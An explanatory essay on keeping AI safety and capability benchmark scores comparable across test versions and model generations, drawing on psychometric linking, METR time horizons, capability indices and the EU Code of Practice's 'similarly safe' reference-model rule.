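Marking saved answers again takes much less work than running a model again, but testers must have saved enough. If they kept only an agent's final message, they can't use a new grader that also examines its actions on those runs. A new definition of a safe answer belongs in the second row if it settles a few doubtful cases. If the definition changes so much that the same score would support a different conclusion about safety, giving the test a new name would mislead fewer people than keeping the old one.

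After a test is repaired, testers may need to rerun only the tasks that changed. Suppose an old agent passed 40 of the 61 Terminal-Bench tasks that did not change and 8 of the 28 that did, for a total of 48 out of 89, or 53.9%. If it passes 12 of the 28 repaired tasks on a rerun, its score on the new version is 52 out of 89, or 58.4%. The earlier results on the 61 unchanged tasks still count, as long as the model, harness and limits for those tasks have stayed the same. If the old model is no longer available, its score applies only to the old version of the test.

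Each batch of a continually refreshed test should have its own version number, and a comparison between generations should use the same batch for both models.

### Secret tasks and repeatable results

The experience with SWE-bench Verified is a good argument for keeping tasks secret. AILuminate has 12,000 public practice prompts in each language and another 12,000 hidden ones for the official test. MLCommons balanced the two sets so that a system should score about the same on both. A much higher score on the practice set could therefore be a sign that the developer trained on it. MLCommons also hides its grader, so that developers can't build it into their products as a filter and get perfect scores for products that aren't perfectly safe.

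Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Because Terminal-Bench's tasks were public, outsiders had identified about half of the 28 defective ones before Buchanan and colleagues' audit found the rest. After AILuminate's official test, a developer receives a report of its grades but cannot see which answers failed. If the grader has misread a new model's style of refusal, the model's developers are the people most likely to notice, but they have little evidence to check.

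A secret test also becomes harder to keep secret the more it is used. Testing a model through its developer's API means sending the prompts to the developer's servers, and MLCommons warns that recorded prompts can easily end up in later training data by accident. If a test stays frozen for five generations of a company's models, the company will receive the prompts at least five times. It could record them each time, unless it has agreed not to keep them and honours that agreement.

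OpenAI favours having experts write more tests privately. This protects the answers, but if the developer owns the test, outsiders have to trust both the test and the developer's account of the result. It would be better for an independent organisation to hold the tasks, especially if it let qualified reviewers inspect them.

Maintainers can also publish tasks when they retire them, together with the models' answers and the grader's verdicts. Other researchers could then check old comparisons for mistakes while maintainers test new models on a secret batch. Some material, such as detailed questions about biological weapons, would be unwise to publish, so a small group of outside reviewers would have to check it instead.

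## Can scores from different tests be put on one scale?

Running earlier models on every new test gives the fairest comparison, but nobody can do it once a developer has withdrawn an old model, and few groups can afford it for dozens of models. Educational testers have long had the same problem because last year's pupils can't come back to sit this year's exam. They deal with it by linking, which uses shared questions or shared test-takers to express scores from different tests on one scale.

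### Shared questions and shared test-takers

Suppose last year's pupils averaged 70 on their exam and this year's pupils averaged 66 on a new one. The new exam may be harder or the new pupils may be weaker, and we can't tell which from the two averages.

*Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook for test designers, lists several ways to separate the two explanations. The same pupils can take both exams, so that any difference in scores comes from the exams. Testers can also randomly split a large population and give each half a different exam, since the halves should be about equally able.

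When the groups may differ in ability, testers need an anchor, such as a set of questions that appears in both exams. Suppose the exams share 20 questions. If both years' pupils average 15 on them, the pupils are about equally able, and the four-point fall comes from the harder exam. If this year's pupils average only 13, at least part of the fall reflects the pupils. The *equate Package Vignette*, a guide to a statistical program for linking tests, notes that this method assumes the anchor captures the groups' entire difference in ability. Twenty algebra questions would be a poor anchor for an exam that is half geometry.

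AI models are well suited to taking both tests. They don't get tired, and a fresh copy of a model has no memory of the first test, so testers don't need to vary the order as they do with people. Giving each test to a random half of the test-takers is less practical because there is no large population of similar models to split.

Shared tasks are most useful when the old model is no longer available. If testers saved its answers to tasks that also appear in the new test, those tasks can serve as the anchor. This works only if the tasks haven't leaked. A new model that has memorised them will look more able than it is. When it then gets an ordinary score on the other tasks, testers will conclude that those tasks are harder than they are and convert the score too generously.

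The strictest form of linking is equating, which makes scores on two versions of a test interchangeable. *Linking and Equating II IRT Methods* (2025), a training module, sets out requirements from the psychometrician William Angoff. Both versions must measure the same ability, and the conversion must be the same whichever version one starts from. An ordinary regression line fails the second requirement because the line that best predicts new scores from old ones is not the reverse of the line that best predicts old from new. Angoff also held that a unique conversion is possible only between parallel tests, which are built to match. Two AI benchmarks from different research groups rarely match that closely, so a conversion between them is an estimate and the scores are not interchangeable.

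### The reading scores of 1986

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils to track what the country's children know. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) describes an apparently substantial fall in reading scores between the previous assessment and 1986 among 9- and 17-year-olds, and a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. Beaton and colleagues ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. Several test procedures had changed, but the existing data weren't enough to determine how much those changes had affected the scores.

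The US Education Department appointed a panel of 15 experts to investigate. As Rothman (1988) reported in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, the panel found that students had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 test and had answered more questions about their backgrounds. It suggested that these changes had hurt the weaker students most, which would fit the wider spread of scores in 1986. The panel also thought the 1984 results might have been unusually high, because school reforms could have temporarily caused more students to drop out, raising the average among the 17-year-olds who remained.

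One member, Jeanne Chall, who directed Harvard's reading laboratory, disagreed. She argued that the decline was real and that a shift away from phonics (teaching reading through the sounds of letters) could have harmed low-achieving 9-year-olds. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula don't change fast enough to explain such a large fall in two years.

NAEP tested the question in its 1988 assessment. *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reports that the analysts concluded the fall probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. A slight decline remained at all three ages before scores recovered in 1988, and the analysts said they did not fully understand it. Zwick (1992), who had worked on the investigation, also attributed the apparent fall only partly to changes in the questions' order and context.

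Keeping the wording of the anchor questions was not enough to make the scores comparable. A safety tester could make the same mistake by moving old prompts into a new harness, or placing them after a long series of other tasks, and treating the results as a continuation of the old ones.

Albert Beaton, who led the analysis, gave educational testers a rule they still quote: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." The National Academies' *A Pragmatic Future for NAEP* (2022) points out that people usually leave out his next sentence, where he said the rule was impossible to follow exactly. Even an unchanged question can start to measure something else. Kolen, in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, describes a science question about acid rain that NAEP used several times between 1978 and 1988. Pupils got better at it, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because they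 knew more science.

Testers can't avoid every change, so they try to measure the effect of a change with a bridge study, in which they run the old and new procedures side by side on comparable groups. NAEP did this in 2004, when it updated its long-term trend test. Haertel (2016), in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*, reports that the two sets of results differed by only a few points. The long-term trend test has kept much the same content for decades, while a separate main test follows changes in what schools teach. Keeping both tests means maintaining two systems, as the version switch in Internet Explorer 8 did. The two tests' trends don't quite agree, even for the years they share.

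NAEP does not always link new scores to old ones. It began new trend lines when it redefined what its science test measured in 2009 and what its writing test measured in 2011, as the National Academies note. A bridge study could have calculated a conversion between the old and new scores, but the tests would still have measured different things.

### Ability minus difficulty

NAEP's modern scales use item response theory, a set of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) applied the same method to programs that play video games, treating each game as a question and each program as a test-taker.

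For whole benchmarks, a simple version of the model is

expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

Here C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability. The function σ, called the logistic function, turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. With a slope of 1, it gives these values:

| Ability minus difficulty | Expected score |
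|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.95 |

Suppose model A has taken tests 1 and 2, model B has taken only test 2, and both tests have a slope of 1.

1. Model A scores 0.88 on test 1, so its ability is 2 units above that test's difficulty.
2. Model A scores 0.50 on test 2, so its ability equals that test's difficulty. Test 2 is therefore 2 units harder than test 1.
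3. Model B scores 0.73 on test 2, so its ability is 1 unit above test 2's difficulty and 3 units above test 1's.
4. On test 1, model B should score σ(3), or about 0.95.

B scores higher than A on the linked scale, 0.95 to 0.88. Comparing A's 0.88 on the first test with B's 0.73 on the second would make B look worse. Adding the 38 points that A lost on the harder test to B's score would give an impossible 1.11.

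The answer depends on the slopes. If test 2 had a slope of 2, B's score of 0.73 would put it only half a unit above A, and its predicted score on test 1 would be 0.92. Testers can't estimate the slope from model A alone, because a single model gives only one point on each test's curve. They need at least two shared models of different ability, and more to check whether the curve fits.

Shared models that score near the maximum are poor anchors. A score of 0.98 places a model 3.9 units above a test's difficulty, and 0.99 places it 4.6 units above. That one-point increase moves the estimate by 0.7 units, while going from 0.50 to 0.51 moves it by only 0.04. A perfect score would imply infinite ability. A saturated safety test is therefore hard to link to its replacement, so testers do better to run the bridge study while the old test still separates models.

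### A scale needs a zero and a unit

The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope would also leave them unchanged. These versions fit the data equally well, so the analyst has to choose a zero point and the size of a unit, much as the Celsius scale was set using the freezing and boiling points of water.

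Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, anchor their scale to WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, by setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, 2.65. The gap of 1.05 units means that on a test with WinoGrande's slope where GPT-4 scored 50%, GPT-5 should score about 74%. The ratio of the two abilities, 1.66, is not a measure of relative capability, because it would change with a different zero.

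### Thirty-eight benchmarks on one scale

Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind wanted to track AI progress for longer than any one benchmark stays useful. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible combinations. Overlapping scores can still connect models that share no benchmark. For example, a model from 2023 and one from 2025 may be comparable if other models were tested on benchmarks from both periods.

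The researchers left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models would contribute little to these links. They then adjusted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. The fitting did not use the models' release dates or the computing power used to train them.

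The resulting order broadly matched researchers' experience, with GPT-5 above o3 and o3 above GPT-4o. Predicted and actual scores also agreed fairly well. The average R² (where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always guessing the average) was 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 0.71 on those with more than 25. The program had fitted the scale to those same scores, so these figures show that one number can summarise the data but don't show that it can predict new results.

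A stricter check used METR's time horizons, a separate measure based on how long tasks take people. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between ability and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models that had both, and validated it on the rest. They report an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data for the same analysis, so combining tests did much better than a typical test alone.

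The data have weaknesses that the fit can't correct. Many scores came from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models, and a model with a better harness would look more capable. The newest benchmarks probably appear harder than they are, because few models had scored well on them. On such a test, most scores lie on the flat part of the curve, where they provide little information about the test's difficulty.

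Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model's abilities. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Someone choosing a model for coding would learn more from its coding scores than from its overall score.

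### When every update moves the old values

Epoch AI uses this method in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new scores arrive. Anthropic fits its own version and reports it in its system cards, including those for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5.1. It sets the zero point by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130.

Each time Anthropic refits the index with new data, the values of earlier models change slightly, even though the models themselves are the same. If a new model does very well on one benchmark and only moderately on the others, the refit may lower the estimated difficulty of that benchmark, and every older model that had gained credit for doing well on it will drop a little. This happens because such estimates depend on which systems and problems the analyst includes, as Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo warned in 2018.

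Fixing one model at 130 keeps the whole scale from shifting between fits, but the other models' values can still change. Values are therefore comparable only within one fit, just as test scores are safest to compare within one system card's table.

In the Fable 5.1 card, Claude Mythos 5.1 has a value of 161.98 and Claude Opus 5 has 160.73. They differ by 1.25 points and their uncertainty intervals overlap, so reporting two decimal places greatly overstates the index's precision. But overlapping intervals don't prove that the models are equally capable. Both values depend on the same estimates of benchmark difficulty, so an error in those estimates may move both together. An interval for the difference between the values would show more directly whether the models differ in capability.

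### Measuring models in human working time

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, uses a similar formula with a more familiar unit. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR models the chance of success as

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon and β is a slope. The logarithm of h plays the part of ability and the logarithm of t plays the part of difficulty.

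METR measures each task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, instead of estimating it from the models' results. The scale therefore has a natural zero and unit, and METR can calculate each model's time horizon separately. Unlike in a capability index, adding a new model doesn't change the older models' values, though changing the tasks still can.

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved the test to different software and re-estimated results for 14 of the 33 models that had earlier results. The other models were no longer available, would have needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools, or had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend.

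These are some of the estimated time horizons, in minutes:

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Between versions 1.0 and 1.1, the older models' horizons went down and the newer models' went up, so progress looked faster. In version 1.0, GPT-5's horizon is about 26 times that of the first GPT-4, and in version 1.1 it is about 61 times. Dividing GPT-5's version 1.1 horizon by GPT-4's version 1.0 horizon would give 40, which is not the ratio in either version.

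For models released since 2023, the estimated time for horizons to double fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the growth rate from about 4.6-fold a year to about 6.9-fold. METR thinks the trend changed because the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The new figure is within the old one's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because the interval shows how far the result might move with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of these tasks were the same.

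Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at about 196 days. METR had not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it used their version 1.0 estimates in both calculations. The agreement is therefore little evidence of how those early models would have scored on the new tasks.

METR checked the effect of changing software with what educational testers would call a bridge study. It ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, while the other three showed no significant difference. On the new tasks, the three models that METR ran with both got very similar horizons. The check supports METR's view that the new tasks and ordinary variation between runs caused most of the changes.

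On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical method that had made the fitted curves too shallow. This lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on those for earlier models. The January figures above, including the 131-day doubling time, predate the correction.

A note that METR published later that month shows how much the choice of curve can matter. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. When the analyst changed its results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours, even though the altered results were better. The model had actually failed a few very easy tasks, and the formula could fit those failures only with a shallow curve, which crossed the 50% mark at longer tasks than the steeper curve fitted to the altered results.

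Leaving out the tasks with public descriptions or solutions also lowered Opus 4.6's horizon, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on these tasks, and METR suspects the model is simply good at this kind of task. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

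The test was also running out of hard tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned on its public page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A scale in hours has no upper limit, but the tasks provide evidence for only part of it.

### Does safety form one scale?

Capability scores fit one scale fairly well because a model that does better on one benchmark usually does better on others. According to the training module on equating, current item-response methods need the tests to measure a single ability, or something close to it. Harmful behaviours may not share a common cause. For example, a developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with weapons without making it less likely to flatter users.

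If a single trait determined every safety score, and more of it always raised the score, models would rank in the same order on every test, apart from chance. But in OpenAI's results, the score for nonviolent illicit behaviour rose from GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant, while the score for hate fell. Some of that may be chance, but a single safety number would hide a difference that many customers would want to know about.

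The two editions of AIR-BENCH allow a direct trial of linking, because the same models took the English prompts from both. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.49 on the new edition. Suppose nobody had run it on the old one. A tester could estimate the missing score with the item-response formula, a slope of 1 and one other model as the link:

| Model used as the link | V3.2's predicted score on the old test |
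|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.63 |

Its real score was 0.69, a rise of 10 points from the earlier DeepSeek R1, which scored 0.59 on the old test. Depending on the link, the tester would have reported a fall of 13 points, no change or a rise of 4.

A proper linking study would use all 14 models and estimate the slopes, so one unusual model would affect the result less. It still could not fully reproduce the scores of the two Llama models, which rank in opposite orders on the two tests. The 3-point gap between them on the new test may be due to chance. If it is real, no single scale on which higher means safer can fit both results.

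Gringras's low reliability estimate for a combined safety score also suggests that the tests don't measure a common trait, though six models are too few to rule one out.

A good statistical fit could also mislead, because the trait behind the scores might not be safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared models' results on safety benchmarks with a general capability score calculated from other tests. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks rose closely with capability. The title is their word for presenting such gains in scores as progress in safety. The models they studied are now old, but the same problem could arise with any set of tests. If an analyst put several such benchmarks on one scale, the fit might be excellent and the scale might still mostly rank models by capability.

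More knowledgeable models do worse on some safety tests, such as those that give higher scores for not knowing how to make weapons. An item-response program can fit this pattern by giving the test a negative slope, which Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo treat as a sign of an unusual item. The fit would improve, but the underlying trait would be knowledge, so a high value would be desirable on some tests and undesirable on others.

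### Changed policies and unequal harms

Linking also fails when the definition of a safe answer changes. In the earlier burglary example, the older model scored 92% under both the old answer key and the new one. A tester who used that model as the link would conclude that the two keys were equally strict, and would convert the newer model's 96% under the new key to 96% under the old one. Its real score under the old key was 40%. The older model almost always refused, so the tester could not tell from its results that the old key marked safe partial answers as failures.

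More shared models would help only if some of them gave partial answers. Even then, the result would show that the two keys reward different behaviour, and no conversion could make them equivalent. NAEP set a better precedent when it started new trend lines for science and writing.

Tests made from an earlier model's failures raise a related problem. The formula assigns each test a single difficulty for all models, but such a test is unusually hard for the model whose failures were used to make it. That model is therefore the worst one to use for linking the scores, even though it may be the only old model with a full set of results.

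An analyst could give up the idea of a single trait and simply average the scores for different harms. That requires a decision about how much each harm matters. Suppose two models have these invented rates of safe answers:

| | Help with weapons | Hateful text |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0.95 |

With equal weights, B leads A by 0.925 to 0.895. If help with weapons counts for more than 62.5% of the total, A leads. Test data can't supply the right weight, because it depends on how bad each kind of failure would be. The average therefore reflects a policy choice and doesn't measure one underlying quality, but it can still be useful if the tester publishes the weights and the separate scores.

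### Linking one danger at a time

Tests of dangerous capabilities are better candidates for a common scale. Hacking and laboratory biology are skills, and a model that solves harder problems in one of these fields will usually solve the easier ones too. METR's tasks already include some on cybersecurity. But a general capability index is a poor substitute for a scale specific to the field, since Ho and colleagues found models that did much better in one area than their overall ability predicted. A model with a modest index could still be unusually good at finding security flaws.

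Putting scores from behaviour tests on one scale is most promising when the tests cover a single kind of harm and use the same policy and grader. For example, the maintainers of a set of self-harm prompts might want to replace ones that have leaked. They could run several models on the old and new sets, choosing models with a wide range of scores and excluding any used to select the prompts. They could then hide each model's old score in turn and predict it from the other models' scores.

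The size of the errors would show how large a change the converted scores can detect. They can reveal a 10-point decline if the predictions are typically wrong by 2 points, but not if they are typically wrong by 8, as they easily could be for the AIR-BENCH models. In that case, the maintainers should publish the two sets of results separately.

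## Which safety decisions depend on comparison with an earlier model?

A developer that can't convert old scores into new ones can still make many safety decisions. To decide whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the developer needs good evidence about that model, and last year's model hardly matters. Other decisions require an earlier model's results.

| Decision | Evidence needed |
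|---|---|
| Can this model do a specified dangerous thing? | A test of this model and a fixed threshold |
| Is this release worse than the last? | Both models' results on the same edition of a test |
| Is progress speeding up? | Several generations on one scale, such as a capability index |
| May a new model rely on an older one's risk assessment? | Evidence that the new model is no more dangerous |

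Drift can affect a threshold decision too. If a model fails an easy hacking test, testers can be fairly confident that it is not an expert hacker. Once models pass that test, testers need a harder one to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. Without one, the developer can still apply the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

### "Similarly safe" models in European law

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies can sign and follow a voluntary code to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, and xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

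*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) bases most of its safety and security chapter on thresholds. Companies must assess at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each, they define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far, which requires judging the pace of progress.

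The chapter also lets a company skip some duties if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older "safe reference model". The company makes this comparison separately for each risk. To serve as the reference, a model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication on July 10, 2025, or it has completed the Code's full risk assessment. In the second case, the company must have judged its risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models.
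- The company knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models. For another company's model, the company needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the weights.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three more:

- The company does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the harm could come about.
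- On relevant, "light-weight" benchmarks that are at least state of the art, the new model's scores are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no difference between the models, for instance in their capabilities, tendencies or safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reason to expect one.

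The company must also allow a safety margin for measurement error and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model.

The score rule treats a lower score as safer, so it suits capability tests but not behaviour tests. A change in how the model tends to behave matters under the last condition, for which the Code sets no rule for comparing scores.

In these comparisons, "model" means a single version. Choosing a different version can change the result, as it did when GPT-5.1 Instant was compared with the two snapshots of its predecessor.

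A company that meets the conditions for a given risk does not have to hire independent evaluators to test for it, or give outside researchers free access to the model to study that risk after release. If the new model qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report. It must still explain to the AI Office how a similarly safe model meets each condition, but it doesn't have to publish a summary of the report, so the public may learn the least about models approved mainly by comparison with an earlier one.

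The rule doesn't allow the new model to score materially higher, so it is of little use for a more capable successor. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives a more typical case, in which a company trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. The company could show that Opus, the largest, is safe and apply similar safeguards to Sonnet. This avoids many of the problems of comparing models across generations, because the company can run the same test on both models in the same week.

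The Code also seems to guard against a slow decline over many releases. If a company skips parts of the full assessment for one model, then on a natural reading that model can't become the reference for the next. The company would have to keep comparing new models with one it had fully assessed.

### If the benchmark has saturated or changed

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. If it were the reference model for cyberattacks, every later model would meet the score condition on that benchmark. But a benchmark that can't measure further improvement is hard to call state of the art. A company that knew from other evidence that its new model was better at hacking would also fail the last condition.

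Comparing scores from different editions of a benchmark can hide a gain in capability. Suppose Claude Opus 5 were the reference for Claude Mythos 5.1 on biological risk. On Anthropic's virology test, Opus 5's score under the old code (0.59) would make Mythos 5.1 (0.58) look no more capable. With Opus 5's score under the new code (0.55), Mythos 5.1 would be three points ahead, and Anthropic would have to argue that the gain was negligible or did not matter. The chapter doesn't explicitly require both scores to come from the same edition. A careful company would rerun the reference model, and if it no longer could, it should carry out the full assessment.

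Chance also affects the result, because the new model has to pass on every benchmark. Suppose a company uses ten independent benchmarks and the two models are equally capable. Leaving ties aside, the new model has one chance in 1,024 of scoring no higher than the earlier model on any of them. Allowing a margin of one standard error on each benchmark raises the chance to 18%, and allowing two raises it to 79%.

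A generous margin can also exempt a model that is more capable than the earlier one. With 200 questions and scores near 50%, two standard errors is 10 percentage points. A company that used only two such benchmarks would, about 71% of the time, pass a model that was really 5 points better on both. Small tests would then make the exemption easier to get, contrary to the purpose of the Code's safety margin.

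Medical researchers handle a similar problem with non-inferiority trials, in which they decide beforehand how much worse a new treatment may be. An AI company could likewise set a limit of 5 points and require the whole 95% interval for the gain in capability to fall below it. If the two models answered separate samples of questions and had equal scores near 50%, the company would need about 770 questions per model to meet this requirement, so a 200-question test would be too small to justify the exemption.

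The benchmarks must also be relevant to the risk. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies that concern EU regulators. They point out that the benchmarks' designers did not set out to measure systemic risks. A well-known benchmark with years of scores may make it easiest to compare models but give the AI Office little information about cyberattacks.

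The Code comes closest to a rule on benchmark drift in its section on updating reports. A company must update its report if it has reason to think that its case for acceptable risk no longer holds, for example because a development has seriously weakened an evaluation as a guide to behaviour outside the test. If a company learned that its model had memorised a key benchmark, it might have to reassess a model already on sale.

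### OpenAI's thresholds and Anthropic's mixture

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for the three areas of dangerous capability it tracks. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI could have made the same decision without any earlier models to compare Astra with.

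Comparing such decisions over time is harder because a company can change its thresholds. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its safety framework no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In late September, the company was working on a framework for safety cases, structured arguments from evidence about risk (OpenAI, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*). If the rewritten rules define "Critical" differently, two models with that label may not be equally dangerous.

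OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to the EU's AI Act. OpenAI notes there that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, so readers need to know which framework a judgment is based on.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) used capability thresholds to determine which safeguards a model needed. It also used a comparison with the last fully assessed model to help determine whether a new model needed a full assessment. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a survey of company frameworks, lists this version of the policy.

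In its 2026 system cards, Anthropic likewise judges virology scores against a fixed level of concern but uses its capability index to compare models.

### Who makes developers keep scores comparable?

A browser that breaks popular pages soon loses users, because they can open the same page in a rival browser and see which one is at fault. Browser makers therefore have a commercial reason to preserve compatibility even where no law requires it.

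AI developers choose most of their own safety tests, run them privately and can stop using them. Customers may notice that a new model refuses too often, but they are unlikely to notice that its system card omits a test the model would have done badly on. Large customers can run their own tests, though few could test whether a model helps with biological weapons.

The Code gives the AI Office some means of checking. Companies must keep a detailed description of their evaluations, with the results, for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. Their reports to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and each update needs a version number and a list of changes. Five samples can show what a test was like but are far too few for a prompt-by-prompt comparison. The AI Office can ask for more. The chapter does not require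 companies to run their old tests on each new model.

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* said the Commission's enforcement would begin on August 2, 2026. How much the AI Office can check depends on its staff. In a 2025 statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs supported expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. They also worried that nobody there was responsible for following developments at the frontier.

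### The complaint about GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5, 2026, but published a system card only for Thinking. Mahajan and a co-author (2026) complained in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* that they could find no published safety evaluations of Pro, although it was probably the best system available for several kinds of work relevant to catastrophic risk. Pro scored 83.3% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.8% for Claude Opus 4.6.

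They had noticed the gap by accident. While preparing another study, they ran LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, a mistake that cost $6,000 in computing. Pro did noticeably better, but they couldn't check the result against a system card because OpenAI hadn't published one for that Pro model either.

Mahajan and the co-author later corrected their post. Pro was probably the Thinking model with extra software that makes several attempts and picks the best, rather than a separate model. OpenAI had also released Pro versions without their own system cards since at least o3-pro, and other people had already objected.

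A commenter's defence, based on OpenAI's earlier statements about o3-pro, was that if the underlying model is safe even when a malicious user builds software around it, OpenAI's own software can't make it unsafe. This is a good argument for a threshold decision, provided testers gave the Thinking model comparable software and as many attempts. OpenAI had recognised the argument's limits in the GPT-5 card. It tested that model's Pro version separately on biology because the extra computation could raise scores and the model was already close to the High threshold.

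The defence doesn't help anyone comparing two generations of Pro. A customer moving from GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro would have no published safety scores for either. The Thinking scores are an uncertain substitute, since the extra software may help one generation more than the other. Under the EU Code, a model's report may need updating if more computation at the time of use materially changes the model's capabilities.

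Mahajan and a co-author proposed that one to three people at an existing organisation run a standard set of tests whenever a developer releases a major model without a substantial system card. The team could give every company's models the same tests, and no developer could quietly drop a test. But the results would arrive only after release, and a developer's filters might block the most important prompts.

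If a model doesn't qualify as similarly safe, the Code requires the company to give some outside evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not train on the prompts or answers from the evaluators' tests without their permission, which should help keep a fixed test secret for longer.

### Should developers have to keep old tests?

If a regulator required every developer to run its old safety tests on each new model, the list of tests would grow with every release, and staff would spend time on tests that every recent model passes. Tests for agents would also need regular repairs, as Terminal-Bench did.

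Under a legal duty, developers would also know exactly which tests they had to do well on, and would be more tempted to train for them. The Code instead calls for state-of-the-art evaluations and does not require companies to repeat assessments that are still appropriate.

Supporters of a duty could reply that a small fixed set of tests alongside the newer ones would be enough. Even at the price of the GPT-5.2 Pro accident, running five benchmarks of similar size on a new model and three predecessors would cost about $120,000, which is a lot for a volunteer group but very little for OpenAI. The developer could pay much less by saving the predecessors' answers, and most models are far cheaper to run than Pro.

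The objection applies to large collections of agent tests and to any public test whose score a company can advertise. It is much weaker against a few hundred prompts that an outside organisation keeps secret. Such a set can reveal a sharp regression, as SecureBio's old refusal requests did, but it is too small to track steady improvement among models that rarely fail.

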